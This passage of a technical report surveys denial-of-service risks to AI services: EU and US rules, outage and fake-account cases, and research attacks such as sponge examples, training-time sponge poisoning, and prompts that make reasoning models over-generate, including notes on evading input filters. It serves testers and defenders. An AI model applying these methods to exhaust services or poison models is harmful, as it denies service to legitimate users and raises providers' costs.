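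NIS2 divides the organisations it covers into essential and important entities. Both have the same security duties, but authorities supervise essential entities more closely and can fine them more. Article 21 requires appropriate and proportionate measures, including incident handling, business continuity, supply-chain security and procedures for checking that the measures work. The directive's definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service, so a flood of requests and an input that requires excessive computation both count if they take the service down. A hospital that relies on a hosted triage model has to consider what it will do when the model is unavailable, even if the supplier is at fault.

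The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 comes closest to setting a measurable level. It defines when certain digital providers must report an incident under NIS2. For a cloud service, an incident is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of the service's users in the EU or over a million of them, whichever number is smaller. A recital counts a service as limited when it responds considerably more slowly than average, so slowness can be reportable here as well. These thresholds apply only to reporting. If a service fails for 20 minutes every afternoon, Article 21 of NIS2 may still require the provider to address the cause.

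Financial firms follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554), which has applied since January 2025 and takes precedence over the corresponding parts of NIS2. Of the EU laws discussed here, DORA comes closest to requiring capacity itself. Article 7 requires systems to have enough capacity to provide services on time and handle peaks in orders, messages or transactions. A bank whose fraud model slows down on the busiest shopping day of the year may therefore have breached DORA even without an attack.

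DORA also requires all but the very smallest firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Article 25 lists suitable methods, including performance, scenario-based and penetration tests. Firms that authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attacks on live production systems.

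A certificate or summary from a threat-led test may contain little about denial of service. Testers working on a live payment system have good reason not to overload it, and many will agree beforehand not to. The performance tests are a better source of evidence, if they included requests that take a lot of computation as well as large numbers of requests.

Article 30 gives financial firms some leverage over suppliers by requiring contracts for services that support a critical or important function to include precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets. A bank that buys such a service from a model provider therefore needs response-time commitments in the contract, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not require.

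### Vehicles

Motor vehicles fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because EU type-approval law already covers them, and that law makes UN Regulation 155 mandatory. Under the regulation, a manufacturer can get a vehicle type approved only if it runs a certified cybersecurity management system, assesses the risks to that type and tests whether the vehicle's protections work.

Annex 5 lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including several forms of denial of service. An attacker might send large amounts of meaningless data to the vehicle's information system, flood the internal network that connects its control units, or disable a remote server that the vehicle depends on. The corresponding mitigation is to detect and recover from a denial-of-service attack.

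These examples concern the volume of messages. An altered road sign that doubles the time a vehicle's object detector takes would not clearly fit any of them. The manufacturer should still consider this attack, because the required risk assessment is not limited to the annex, but an assessor who works through the listed examples could miss it. The regulation sets no maximum delay, and the manufacturer must show that its protections are sufficient.

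### SP 800-53 and its planned AI overlay

US federal agencies must choose their security controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, which other organisations use voluntarily or because a contract requires it. Control SC-5 covers denial of service. STIGViewer's copy of the entry, *Denial-of-service Protection*, lists it in the low, moderate and high baselines, the minimum sets of controls for systems of increasing importance, so almost every federal system needs it.

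SC-5 leaves each organisation to fill in the details. In the wording that The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 LOW SC-5* reproduces, the organisation lists the types of denial-of-service event it will address, chooses whether to "protect against" or merely "limit" their effects, and names the controls it will use for each. An organisation that lists only "network flooding" can comply without considering prompts that take a lot of computation, so readers need to see what it wrote before they can judge a claim of compliance. The accompanying discussion helps a little, because it lists poor capacity planning as well as attacks among the causes of denial of service.

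A neighbouring control, SC-6, covers allocating resources by priority or quota. It applies when one user's request delays everyone else's, but none of the baselines includes it, so agencies that want it must add it themselves.

NIST is writing overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI. Only the overlay for predictive AI has published control text, in a discussion draft that uses the examples of forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. In this draft, NIST (2026) proposes SC-5(3), an enhancement of SC-5 on detection and monitoring that is not in the moderate baseline. NIST assumes that ordinary IT services already protect the system against denial of service. For the AI part, it asks organisations to guard against "uncontrolled queries" and altered inputs that affect performance, and to treat activity outside known thresholds as a possible attack. It also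 warns that a system can deny service to itself by updating its model in an uncontrolled loop.

The draft leaves the thresholds to the organisation. It also appears to contain a mapping error. It links SC-5(3) to attack NISTAML.031, which in NIST's own taxonomy is model extraction, or copying a model through its answers. The draft also lists that number under its control against exfiltration, where it makes sense. Anyone building a test plan from the overlay should map SC-5(3) to the taxonomy's availability attacks instead.

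NIST intended to issue a full draft for public comment by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. The project page was updated on 20 October 2026 but still offered the January outline. The page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after a US executive order changed the terminology. A separate volume will cover assistants based on language models, so a chatbot provider cannot yet rely on an overlay.

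### Taxonomies and voluntary standards

NIST finalized its taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, on 24 March 2025, according to the publications list in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). The taxonomy describes an availability attack as deliberate interference with other people's timely and reliable access to a system. Attackers can do this by poisoning data or models, or by using queries to increase the work a model does. NIST calls the second kind energy-latency attacks, and they include sponge examples. Because the poisoning category includes attacks on accuracy, a supplier could report tests for "availability attacks" under this taxonomy without having measured any delay.

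OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of risks for language-model applications that security teams use as a checklist. The tenth risk in the 2025 list is "Unbounded Consumption". It replaced "Model Denial of Service" and also covers running up the victim's bill and extracting a model through repeated queries. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the entry to two older categories of software weakness, uncontrolled resource consumption and excessive iteration. Excessive iteration resembles a model that keeps generating without a limit.

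ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, has an entry for denial of AI service that covers floods of requests and inputs crafted to waste computation. A separate entry, "Cost Harvesting", covers attacks that drive up the victim's costs. Testers can use the two entries to check that their test plan covers financial damage as well as delay.

The European telecommunications standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard sets out thirteen principles running from design to disposal. It does not define denial of service, but it defines an adversarial attack as crafted input that causes errors or "unintended outcomes". That wording fits sponge examples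 better than the AI Act's, which refers to mistakes. The UK government's code of practice, from which the standard developed, gives API rate limits as an example of a control. The limits are meant to hinder reverse engineering and poisoning, and a limit chosen for that purpose may be far too high to preserve capacity.

EN 304 223 is a full European Standard but not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so a supplier that follows it gains no presumption of conformity. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard.

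ISO/IEC (2026) published standard 27090 on 14 October 2026. The standard gives guidance on security threats specific to AI systems. That scope fits inputs that take a lot of computation to process, but it probably leaves ordinary traffic floods to general security standards. A buyer should check that a supplier who cites the standard has specifically addressed resource exhaustion.

The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue, has the most concrete wording. Its *Resource Exhaustion & DoS Resilience* control (version 2026.2) specifies quotas, workload controls and automatic suspension of runaway AI agents. Each can be checked separately, although the organisation still has to choose the size of each quota.

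The table compares the documents.

| Document | Whom it binds | Floods | Costly inputs | Measurable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, fully from December 2027 | Yes, by name | Yes, on a broad reading | None |
| NIS2 | Essential and important entities, through national law | Yes, by effect | Yes, by effect | Reporting thresholds for some digital providers |
| DORA | Financial firms | Yes, by effect | Yes, by effect | Firms set targets, including in supplier contracts |
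| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | Yes, by name | Only through the wider risk assessment | None |
| SP 800-53, SC-5 | US federal agencies | If the organisation lists them | If the organisation lists them | Left to the organisation |
| Draft overlay for predictive AI | Nobody yet | Left to ordinary IT protection | Partly | Left to the organisation |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Nobody | Not its focus | Yes, as energy-latency attacks | None |
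| EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Partly, through API controls | Arguably, as adversarial attacks | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Probably not | Within its scope | None |
| OWASP, "Unbounded Consumption" | Nobody | Yes | Yes | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Nobody | Yes | Yes | None |
| Secure Controls Framework | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Yes, through quotas | Yes, through workload controls | Left to the organisation |

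## Flooding a service with requests

An attacker can flood a service without knowing anything about the model it runs. The requests or network packets usually come from many machines at once, which makes the flood a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. A request passes through a network link, a connection handler, a login check and a queue before it reaches a GPU. If any of these is overloaded, users lose the service even if the model is idle.

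### Where a flood does its damage

A flood of prompts would overload a service's GPUs long before it filled the network link. A typical prompt of about 900 tokens is roughly 4 kilobytes of text, so a link of 10 gigabits a second could carry about 300,000 prompts a second. The GPU in Anwar and Keshvadi's trial run completed 1.56 requests a second, so a thousand like it would complete only about 1,560. An attacker who wants to block the link sends junk packets instead, and surviving that attack is no evidence that a service can withstand a flood of prompts.

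A load balancer behind the link spreads requests over the servers and keeps a record of every open connection. The number of open connections equals the arrival rate multiplied by how long each one lasts. At 100 requests a second and 10 seconds per answer, that is 1,000 connections. If a queue at the model stretches the time per answer to 60 seconds, the load balancer has to hold 6,000 connections, even though requests arrive at the same rate.

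Login is an attractive target because servers deliberately make password checks slow to hinder guessing, and because an attacker who blocks it can keep people out without sending a prompt. Ordinary faults at OpenAI illustrate how much depends on identity and authentication services. OpenAI (2026) reported that cloud maintenance on 19 July 2026 removed one regional copy of a database behind an internal identity service, and some ChatGPT users could not load or continue conversations for about an hour. Six days later, a faulty configuration update disrupted a service that handles authentication, and OpenAI saw errors across ChatGPT, its developer API and its coding tool Codex.

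Requests that get past login wait in a queue for the model workers, the servers that run the model. A flood delays answers if the queue is long and causes rejections if it is short. Losing workers has the same effect as receiving more requests. In March 2026, an internal scheduler at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once, which reduced the available model capacity and caused errors and delays for about 30 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

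The workers and the login system also rely on shared services such as databases, and overloading one of those can disable several products at once. On 2 June 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), a configuration change made an internal service connect repeatedly to a shared backend until it used up capacity that other services needed. API requests stalled before the model began processing them, and some ChatGPT users could not log in. The component that supports rate limits for Codex also failed, so Codex rejected legitimate requests with the error code for "too many requests". A tester who sees that code should check whether the sender exceeded a limit.

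The shared service may belong to another company. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* describes how, when Anthropic's chatbot Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok failed on 3 September 2026, the coding tool Cursor also had problems because it sends requests to their models. A flood aimed at a model provider would likewise disrupt the provider's customers, however well they had protected their own servers.

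### How retries prolong an overload

Most client software gives up on a request after a set time and tries again. This works well when a single request fails by chance, but during an overload it adds requests when the service can least handle them. If clients retry every failed request twice and every attempt fails, 9 requests a second become 27. OpenAI's Python library has used two retries as its default.

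Partial failures also add load. If a share p of attempts fails and the client retries up to twice,

attempts per original request = 1 + p + p²

| Attempts that fail | Attempts per original request | Load from 9 original requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 15.8 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 24.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

(The table assumes that attempts fail independently of each other and that a failed attempt takes as much work as a successful one. A server that rejects requests at the door spends far less on each.)

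The first row matters most for a service that normally runs close to its limit. A server that can complete 10 requests a second and receives 9 has spare capacity for one more. A fault that makes one attempt in ten fail uses up nearly all of that capacity, and waits then become very long, according to the formula for a simple queue.

When clients time out and retry, an overload can continue after its cause has gone. Suppose the same server receives 15 requests a second for one minute and then 9 again. If every client waits, the minute leaves a backlog of 300 requests, which the server clears in five minutes at one a second. Now suppose that clients give up after 10 seconds and retry twice, while the server works through its queue in order without removing abandoned requests. After 20 seconds of the surge, 100 requests are waiting, and every request that joins behind them will time out. When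 the surge ends, the 9 new requests a second still turn into 27 attempts, so the queue keeps growing by 17 a second. The server spends almost all its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. It starts to recover only when new requests drop below about 3.3 a second, although it handled 9 a second before the surge.

Real clients are less uniform than this. Some people leave, and many servers cancel a request when the client disconnects. This avoids work on requests still in the queue, but the work already done on half-written answers is wasted. Clients that wait for a longer, randomized time before each retry spread out the extra load but don't remove it. Retries can also multiply where software has several layers. If an app, a gateway and a client library each make up to three attempts, one click can produce 27 requests to the model.

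Congestion slowed the arrival of requests in Anwar and Keshvadi's runs, but retries make requests arrive faster, so a load test whose clients never retry will underestimate how long an outage lasts. OpenAI did not say whether the repeated connections of 2 June were retries, but they did the same kind of damage. An earlier four-hour outage, in December 2024, also began inside the company. Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new monitoring system overwhelmed its cluster's control servers by making thousands of machines send them demanding requests at the same time.

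### Requests spread over many accounts

A per-account rate limit controls total traffic only if the number of accounts is small. Suppose a service allows each account 60 requests a minute and can complete 10 requests a second. Ten accounts sending at the limit use all of its capacity. An attacker with 4,000 accounts can do the same by sending one request from each about every seven minutes. With 15,000 accounts, the interval is about 25 minutes, which is longer than many real users wait between requests. A per-account limit low enough to stop this would be too strict for real users.

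The best public evidence that anyone operates accounts on this scale comes from campaigns to copy models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an effort to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models, probably to train another model on it. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) gives the numbers from that disclosure: up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and more than 15,000 users with similar prompts overall.

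That is about four requests per user in two days, or one every eleven seconds from all users combined, which would not slow a large service. Nobody tried to make ChatGPT unavailable, although The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) called the incident a "huge attack" on the chatbot. The figures also don't prove that one attacker held 15,000 accounts, and OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators were a single group. OpenAI linked a core of them to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

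Anthropic has reported larger volumes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites an Anthropic report that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. In an earlier case, Anthropic connected the accounts through their IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot, and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* adds that one campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it mixed several types of account.

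Someone flooding a service has two advantages over someone copying a model. The first is that a flood can consist of ordinary questions with nothing in common, whereas extracting hidden reasoning takes a particular kind of prompt, and OpenAI found most of the accounts through similar prompts. The second is that a flood can do its damage in minutes, while OpenAI needed until 28 July to shut down a campaign that had peaked on the 24th and 25th. However, the attacker has to obtain accounts, and these are more expensive when the service asks for a phone number or a payment card. A test that sends all its traffic from one account examines little besides the rate limit, so the attacker budget, meaning the resources a test grants the simulated attacker, should include the number of accounts.

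### Attack bots that pose as AI agents

Some floods now imitate the traffic of AI systems. In the Russian news report *ChatGPT ни при чем* (2026), StormWall, which sells DDoS protection, said it recorded the first such attacks in Russia in September and October 2026 and that similar ones had occurred abroad earlier. The bots used the names of real AI agents, such as GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, in the User-Agent field, where a program identifies itself to a website. News media received 32% of the attacks, online shops 26%, banks 17% and telecoms companies 14%. The attackers mostly chose sites that allowed AI crawlers.

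The sender can write anything in the User-Agent field, so an attacker can avoid the limits of a service that exempts known agents by name. The bots that StormWall identified were recognisable because they requested pages and APIs that the real agents rarely visit. A site can also check whether the sender's IP address is in the ranges that OpenAI publishes for its crawlers.

This account comes from a vendor that sells protection against the threat, and the report gives shares without the number of attacks they are based on. StormWall's forecast that such bots will make up 5–10% of all bot traffic in Russia by the end of 2026 deserves particular caution. The targets were mainly websites, not machine learning services, though a hosted model that accepts requests from other companies' agents has the same problem telling real agents from fake ones.

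### Attacks, surges and faults

Two well-known outages are considered attacks because the providers described them that way. In November 2023, OpenAI attributed periodic ChatGPT outages to an abnormal traffic pattern that resembled a DDoS attack. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, but anyone can make such a claim, and the popular features OpenAI had launched two days earlier may also have increased traffic. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had just become famous, restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. IBTimes Australia's *DeepSeek Down?* instead attributes the disruptions and registration limits in those weeks to a flood of new users. Both accounts may be true, since an attack does more damage to a service already at capacity.

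When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, the providers gave explanations other than an attack, although the timing looked more like a coordinated attack than the previous two cases did. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, which took Grok down for three and a half hours, and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". SpaceXAI did not disclose what caused the outage. Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, referred only to an infrastructure issue. A shared cause for Claude and Grok is therefore plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed one. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's failure to a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous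 outages* (2026).

ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions another theory, popular among users, that people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), by the outage tracker IsDown, notes that users saw error 404 ("not found"), which counts against this theory. An overloaded server is more likely to time out or report that it is busy, while a misrouted request can easily produce a 404. The theory is still possible, however, because IsDown received complaints 16 minutes before OpenAI acknowledged the problem, and so before the stated start of the routing error. ChatGPT also had a second period of errors later, which OpenAI's routing explanation doesn't obviously cover.

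Complaints are weak evidence of an outage because people report whatever they believe is down. Downdetector, which collects such reports, also showed a spike for Google's Gemini that morning, though Google never confirmed a full outage. By the next day nobody had publicly identified a DDoS attack as the common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the providers had named no common cause at all. OpenAI's status page now lists a write-up of its own outage as published, which is a better source to cite for the incident than the early press reports.

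A server can also be overloaded when total demand hasn't changed, if too much of the traffic is routed to it. OpenAI (2026) explained that a routing change on 14 July 2026 sent far more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of the available capacity. OpenAI reversed the change at 5:18 p.m., and the service had recovered by about 5:19.

Protection against floods can also cause an outage. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 23 July 2026 a maintenance failure at one of its infrastructure providers cut off traffic to one region. Services had begun to recover by 11:16 a.m., when the provider's automatic DDoS protection switched on in other regions and dropped traffic. Full recovery took another three hours. OpenAI did not explain what triggered the protection, but a sudden return of traffic, plus retries, could look enough like an attack to do so. In September 2025, misconfigured DDoS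 rules at OpenAI blocked some of the code that ChatGPT's web page needs, and up to 20% of page loads failed to show an answer.

Investigators can compare four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Attack | Surge in demand | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Traffic rises before errors | Traffic rises before errors, often after a launch or a rival's outage | Errors come first; retries then raise traffic |
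| Senders | Many new or linked accounts and addresses | Established users and normal sign-ups | The usual users |
| Behaviour | Few senders read the answer or continue the conversation | Normal use | Normal use, with repeated attempts |
| What restores service | Blocking the suspected senders | Adding capacity, or waiting | Reversing a change or repairing a component |

The order of events is the most useful of these, and establishing it requires request logs with accurate times, including for rejected requests. Recovery after a block is weaker evidence of an attack than it looks, because blocking any large group of senders reduces the load, whether they are attackers or customers. When a service recovers within a minute of a change being reversed, as on 14 July, the problem is hard to explain except as a fault.

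Without such records, the cause of an outage is unknown. DeepSeek had a partial outage in October 2026 and said only that it was investigating. A flooding attack, a surge in users or a broken component could each have caused what users saw, so the incident should not be counted as an attack.

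## Inputs and poisoned models that raise the cost of each request

A flood needs many requests, but an attacker with only a few accounts can send requests that each take far more computation than usual, or tamper with a model so that everyone's requests do. Some researchers have measured the effects by counting output tokens, others by estimating energy use or timing the attacker's own request, and a few by looking at what happened to other users. A large effect on one of these measures doesn't imply a large effect on another. An answer thirty times as long may delay nobody else if the server has spare capacity, and a device can use twice the energy and still answer on time.

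### Sponge examples

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples in 2020. Their attack exploits two properties of neural networks.

Many of the numbers inside a network are zero, because a common type of artificial neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications to save time and energy. An attacker can alter a picture so that fewer neurons output zero. The chip then skips fewer multiplications and uses more time and energy, although the network may still label the picture correctly.

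The damage from this mechanism has a ceiling. If a share z of the operations normally involves zeros and the chip skips them all, a picture that leaves no zeros multiplies the number of operations by

1 / (1 − z)

Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, cite an average of 44% for z, which gives a factor of about 1.8. They also describe an early chip that skipped zeros, which made it 1.37 times as fast and halved its energy use. An attack that cancelled both gains would double the chip's energy use but lengthen its computing time by only 37%. If the camera classifier that needs 20 milliseconds per picture ran on such a chip, it would need about 27 milliseconds under attack. It would still keep up with 30 pictures a second, but its battery could run down up to twice as fast. This kind of attack has almost no effect on a chip that doesn't skip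 zeros.

The other property is that some computations have no fixed length. A translation model takes more steps when a text splits into more tokens or leads to a longer translation, whatever chip it runs on. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) summarise the original measurements in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*. Energy and delay rose roughly 30-fold on language models whose internals the attackers knew. In a test on a commercial translation service, where the attackers saw only the output, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Both results are for the request that carried the sponge example, not for other customers' requests.

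Image systems can also contain steps of variable length. An object detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes and then removes the duplicates. The Phantom Sponges attack adds a pattern to the picture that produces a flood of boxes, so the removal step takes longer. The Phantom Sponges paper also reports a failed attempt to increase the detector's main computation with one fixed pattern. Other networks stop early once they are confident of an answer, and an attacker can keep their confidence low so that every picture passes through all the layers. A tester should therefore start by finding which steps take longer on some inputs than on others.

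Müller and Quiring later found that plain, uniform images have an effect similar to that of sponge examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, take this as a sign that sponge behaviour can arise without an input optimised for the worst case. The finding concerns how many operations a chip can skip, so a camera facing a blank wall might use more energy than one watching a busy street, with no attacker involved. Plain images belong in the baseline of any energy test and are also a simple first attack to try.

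### Sponge poisoning

A sponge example increases the computation a model needs for a single input, so the attacker has to keep sending such inputs. Cinà and colleagues instead poison the model during training so that every ordinary input takes more computation.

In the main scenario, a company outsources training to an attacker. The company hands over its data and specifies the accuracy it needs, and the attacker returns a model that meets that requirement. During training, the attacker rewards the model for correct answers and, on a small part of the data, also for having more active neurons. The size of that part made almost no difference to the result. This matters for federated learning, where many participants train a model together and an attacker may control only a few of the updates.

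Cinà and colleagues report that poisoning increased the number of active neurons, so the models lost nearly all the energy savings that a zero-skipping chip provides. Accuracy stayed high, so a buyer who checks only accuracy would accept such a model. Cinà and colleagues also argue that a poisoned model would make denial of service easier, because fewer requests would overwhelm it. That inference is reasonable, but the ceiling of 1 / (1 − z) applies here too. A 1.8-fold increase in load would overwhelm a service that normally runs at 90% of capacity, but not one with plenty of spare capacity.

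The attacker can also tune the model to stay just under the buyer's energy limit, so that it passes a test against that limit. Testers are more likely to detect the extra energy use if they compare the model with one of the same design from a trusted source, using the same inputs and chip. Counting the active neurons in each layer helps to locate the difference, since layers that normally produce many zeros are the most vulnerable.

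Raptis and Stratigopoulos also mention SkipSponge, a later attack that alters a trained model's weights without retraining it. Even if a model was trained safely, a copy downloaded from somewhere else could therefore be a sponge model.

### Spiking networks

In a spiking neural network, neurons communicate through brief pulses called spikes, and the special chips that run these networks do work only when a spike arrives. This makes the networks attractive for small sensors that must stay on all day, but it also makes their energy use depend much more directly on the input than a conventional network's does.

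In July 2026, Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three such networks, which recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. Altering each input individually increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, and the network kept its original answer at least 98% of the time. The attacker has to know the network's internals and compute a new alteration for each input between the sensor and the chip, which is hardly practical on a live device. So they also made a single fixed pattern for each network, in about a minute, and applied it to every input, but this increased the number of operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24. An attacker might deliver the pattern through a tampered sensor driver or a fixed light in the camera's view.

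Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated these energy figures by counting operations and multiplying them by 23.6 picojoules, the published figure for one operation on Intel's Loihi chip. They estimate that the gesture network uses about 9 millijoules for an ordinary input, and that the attack that uses the most energy adds 13.24 millijoules. If a device classified one gesture a second and used its 10 watt-hour battery for nothing else, the battery would last about 46 days normally, 19 under the individual attack and at least 37 with the fixed pattern. A real device also powers a sensor and probably a radio, so the attacks would shorten its battery life by a smaller proportion.

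The attacker tries not to delay the decision, because a slow device would attract attention. A test that checks only accuracy and response time would therefore miss this attack, so testers also have to measure power use.

### Why long answers cost so much

Over-generation does to a language model what the translation attack did in 2020, by lengthening a computation that has no fixed length. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the provider's cost for one request as

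cost ≈ κ × (prompt tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the average cost per token. Under a flat subscription, the customer pays the same for 500 tokens as for 20,000, and the provider bears the difference.

This formula is good enough for estimating a bill, but it understates the burden on memory, because a longer answer both fills more of the KV cache and holds it for longer. Counting one cached token for one step as one unit, an answer of n tokens to a prompt of p tokens uses

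memory over time ≈ n × p + n² / 2

With a 60-token prompt, making the answer seven times as long, from 2,500 to 17,500 tokens, multiplies the memory used over time by 47.

### How an input delays the end of an answer

At each step of an answer, there is some probability that the model will generate the end marker and stop. If that probability had a constant value h, the average answer would be 1/h tokens long. With a limit of L tokens on the answer, the average becomes

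average length = (1 − (1 − h)^L) / h

An attacker tries to make h small. If an attack reduces h to one in 10,000, the average answer is about 3,400 tokens under a limit of 4,096, about 8,100 under a limit of 16,384, and about 9,600 under a limit of 32,768. The attack is equally strong in each case, so output lengths from experiments with different limits can't be compared directly.

In practice, the probability of stopping varies from one token to the next. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar lower bound on the expected length, assuming this probability stays below a fixed level for the rest of the answer.

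Early attacks on language models made a model repeat a phrase or directly lowered the probability of the end marker. Attackers usually needed access to the model's internals. The prompts they found looked like gibberish, so a filter that measures how unlikely a text is can easily catch them.

Reasoning models are another target because they examine and reconsider their work before they answer, and an attacker only has to prolong that process. *Inducing Overthink*, an ICML 2026 paper, exploits problems with missing or contradictory information, which tend to make reasoning models produce long, redundant reasoning. The attack is difficult to distinguish from legitimate use because the model may be doing what its developers trained it to do, and its output can look like the reasoning a hard question requires.

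AutoDoS, an earlier attack, needs no access to the model's internals. It improves its prompts step by step using the victim's responses. In the comparison on Liu and colleagues' project page, an AutoDoS prompt had 5,215 tokens and produced 2.22 tokens of output per token of input, while their own attack, ReasoningBomb, produced 286.69. ReasoningBomb's ratio is 129 times higher largely because its prompts are much shorter. AutoDoS still produced about 11,600 tokens of output (5,215 × 2.22), roughly two thirds of what ReasoningBomb produced, and a long answer occupies the server whatever the length of the prompt. A more serious weakness of AutoDoS is that the input filter in Liu and colleagues' test flagged every one of its prompts. With an output check added, their defences flagged only 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's requests.

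### ThinkTrap, ReasoningBomb and Chatter Attack

ThinkTrap requires the least knowledge. The attacker sends a prompt, counts the tokens in the response and uses the count to choose the next prompt. Li and colleagues tested it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and the small Llama 3.2, with 20-token prompts and an output limit of 4,096 tokens. They counted an attack as successful when the output reached about that limit.

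A search that used 10,000 tokens was enough to find long outputs on four of the eight models, while the others took up to 100,000. Since 10,000 tokens cover fewer than three full-length answers, long outputs can't have been hard to find on the first four. At the prices Li and colleagues list, no search cost more than 44 cents. They report strong results on seven of the eight models. On Llama 3.2 with a very small budget, an older sponge method found longer outputs than theirs did.

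The prompts transferred poorly. Those that worked on one Llama-based model drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models, but they often worked on models that had learned from the same DeepSeek R1 training data. An attacker may therefore have to search again after a provider changes its model. For the same reason, a tester who uses a fixed list of old attack prompts could mistake a vulnerable model for a safe one.

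ReasoningBomb trains a separate language model to write attack prompts that read like ordinary puzzles. Training requires access to the internals of one open model, which the attacker uses to predict how long a prompt will keep a model reasoning. After training, the attacker needs only normal access to the target model. Liu and colleagues tested the prompts on ten models, including the commercial Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and the average output was 18,759 tokens.

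They describe this as six to seven times the output for harmless questions, but the multiple depends on which harmless questions are used for comparison. Under attack, the reasoning models produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, nearly 16 times the 1,222 for a set of short factual questions but only 4.5 times the 4,276 for a set of harder ones. A service whose users mostly ask hard questions already handles long answers, so the attack adds relatively less to its load.

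The predictor judges a candidate prompt in about 0.2 milliseconds, whereas waiting for a victim model's full response took 23 seconds at first and 191 seconds once the prompts had become effective. From these times, Liu and colleagues calculate a speed-up of about 439,000-fold, but this covers only the judging of prompts and excludes the time needed to train the model that writes them. The predictions are also approximate. On a model the predictor had not seen, their correlation with the actual response length was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation.

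Chatter Attack adds a short text that leads a reasoning model to begin its answer with a statement of self-doubt and return to it repeatedly. The stronger version requires full access to the model. Miao and colleagues call their other version black-box, but it seems to need more access than ThinkTrap does, because its search uses the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services don't reveal.

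Miao and colleagues' headline figure, an output 31.5 times as long, is their largest result. It comes from a model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the average answer grew from 424 tokens to 13,346. The average time per request rose from 4.7 to 105.4 seconds, and accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.4%, mainly because many answers hit the limit of 16,384 tokens before they were finished. On the same problems, the stronger version of the attack lengthened the output of two other open models by factors of 3.3 and 7.8. When the researchers reused their texts on hosted models, the output of DeepSeek-R1 grew by only 24% and that of OpenAI's o3 by a factor of 2.2. A new search against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached a factor of 12.

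| | ThinkTrap | ReasoningBomb | Chatter Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | Only the victim's output | Internals of one open model, then only normal access to the victim | Full internals, or apparently token probabilities in the black-box version |
| Models tested | 8 | 10 | 3 open models and 3 hosted ones |
| Output length | About 4,096 tokens, the limit in the test | 18,759 tokens on average | 3.3 to 31.5 times normal on open models, 1.2 to 12 times on hosted ones (GSM8K) |
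| Search cost | 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per model, at most $0.44 | About 0.2 ms to judge a prompt; no total cost including training | No total cost |
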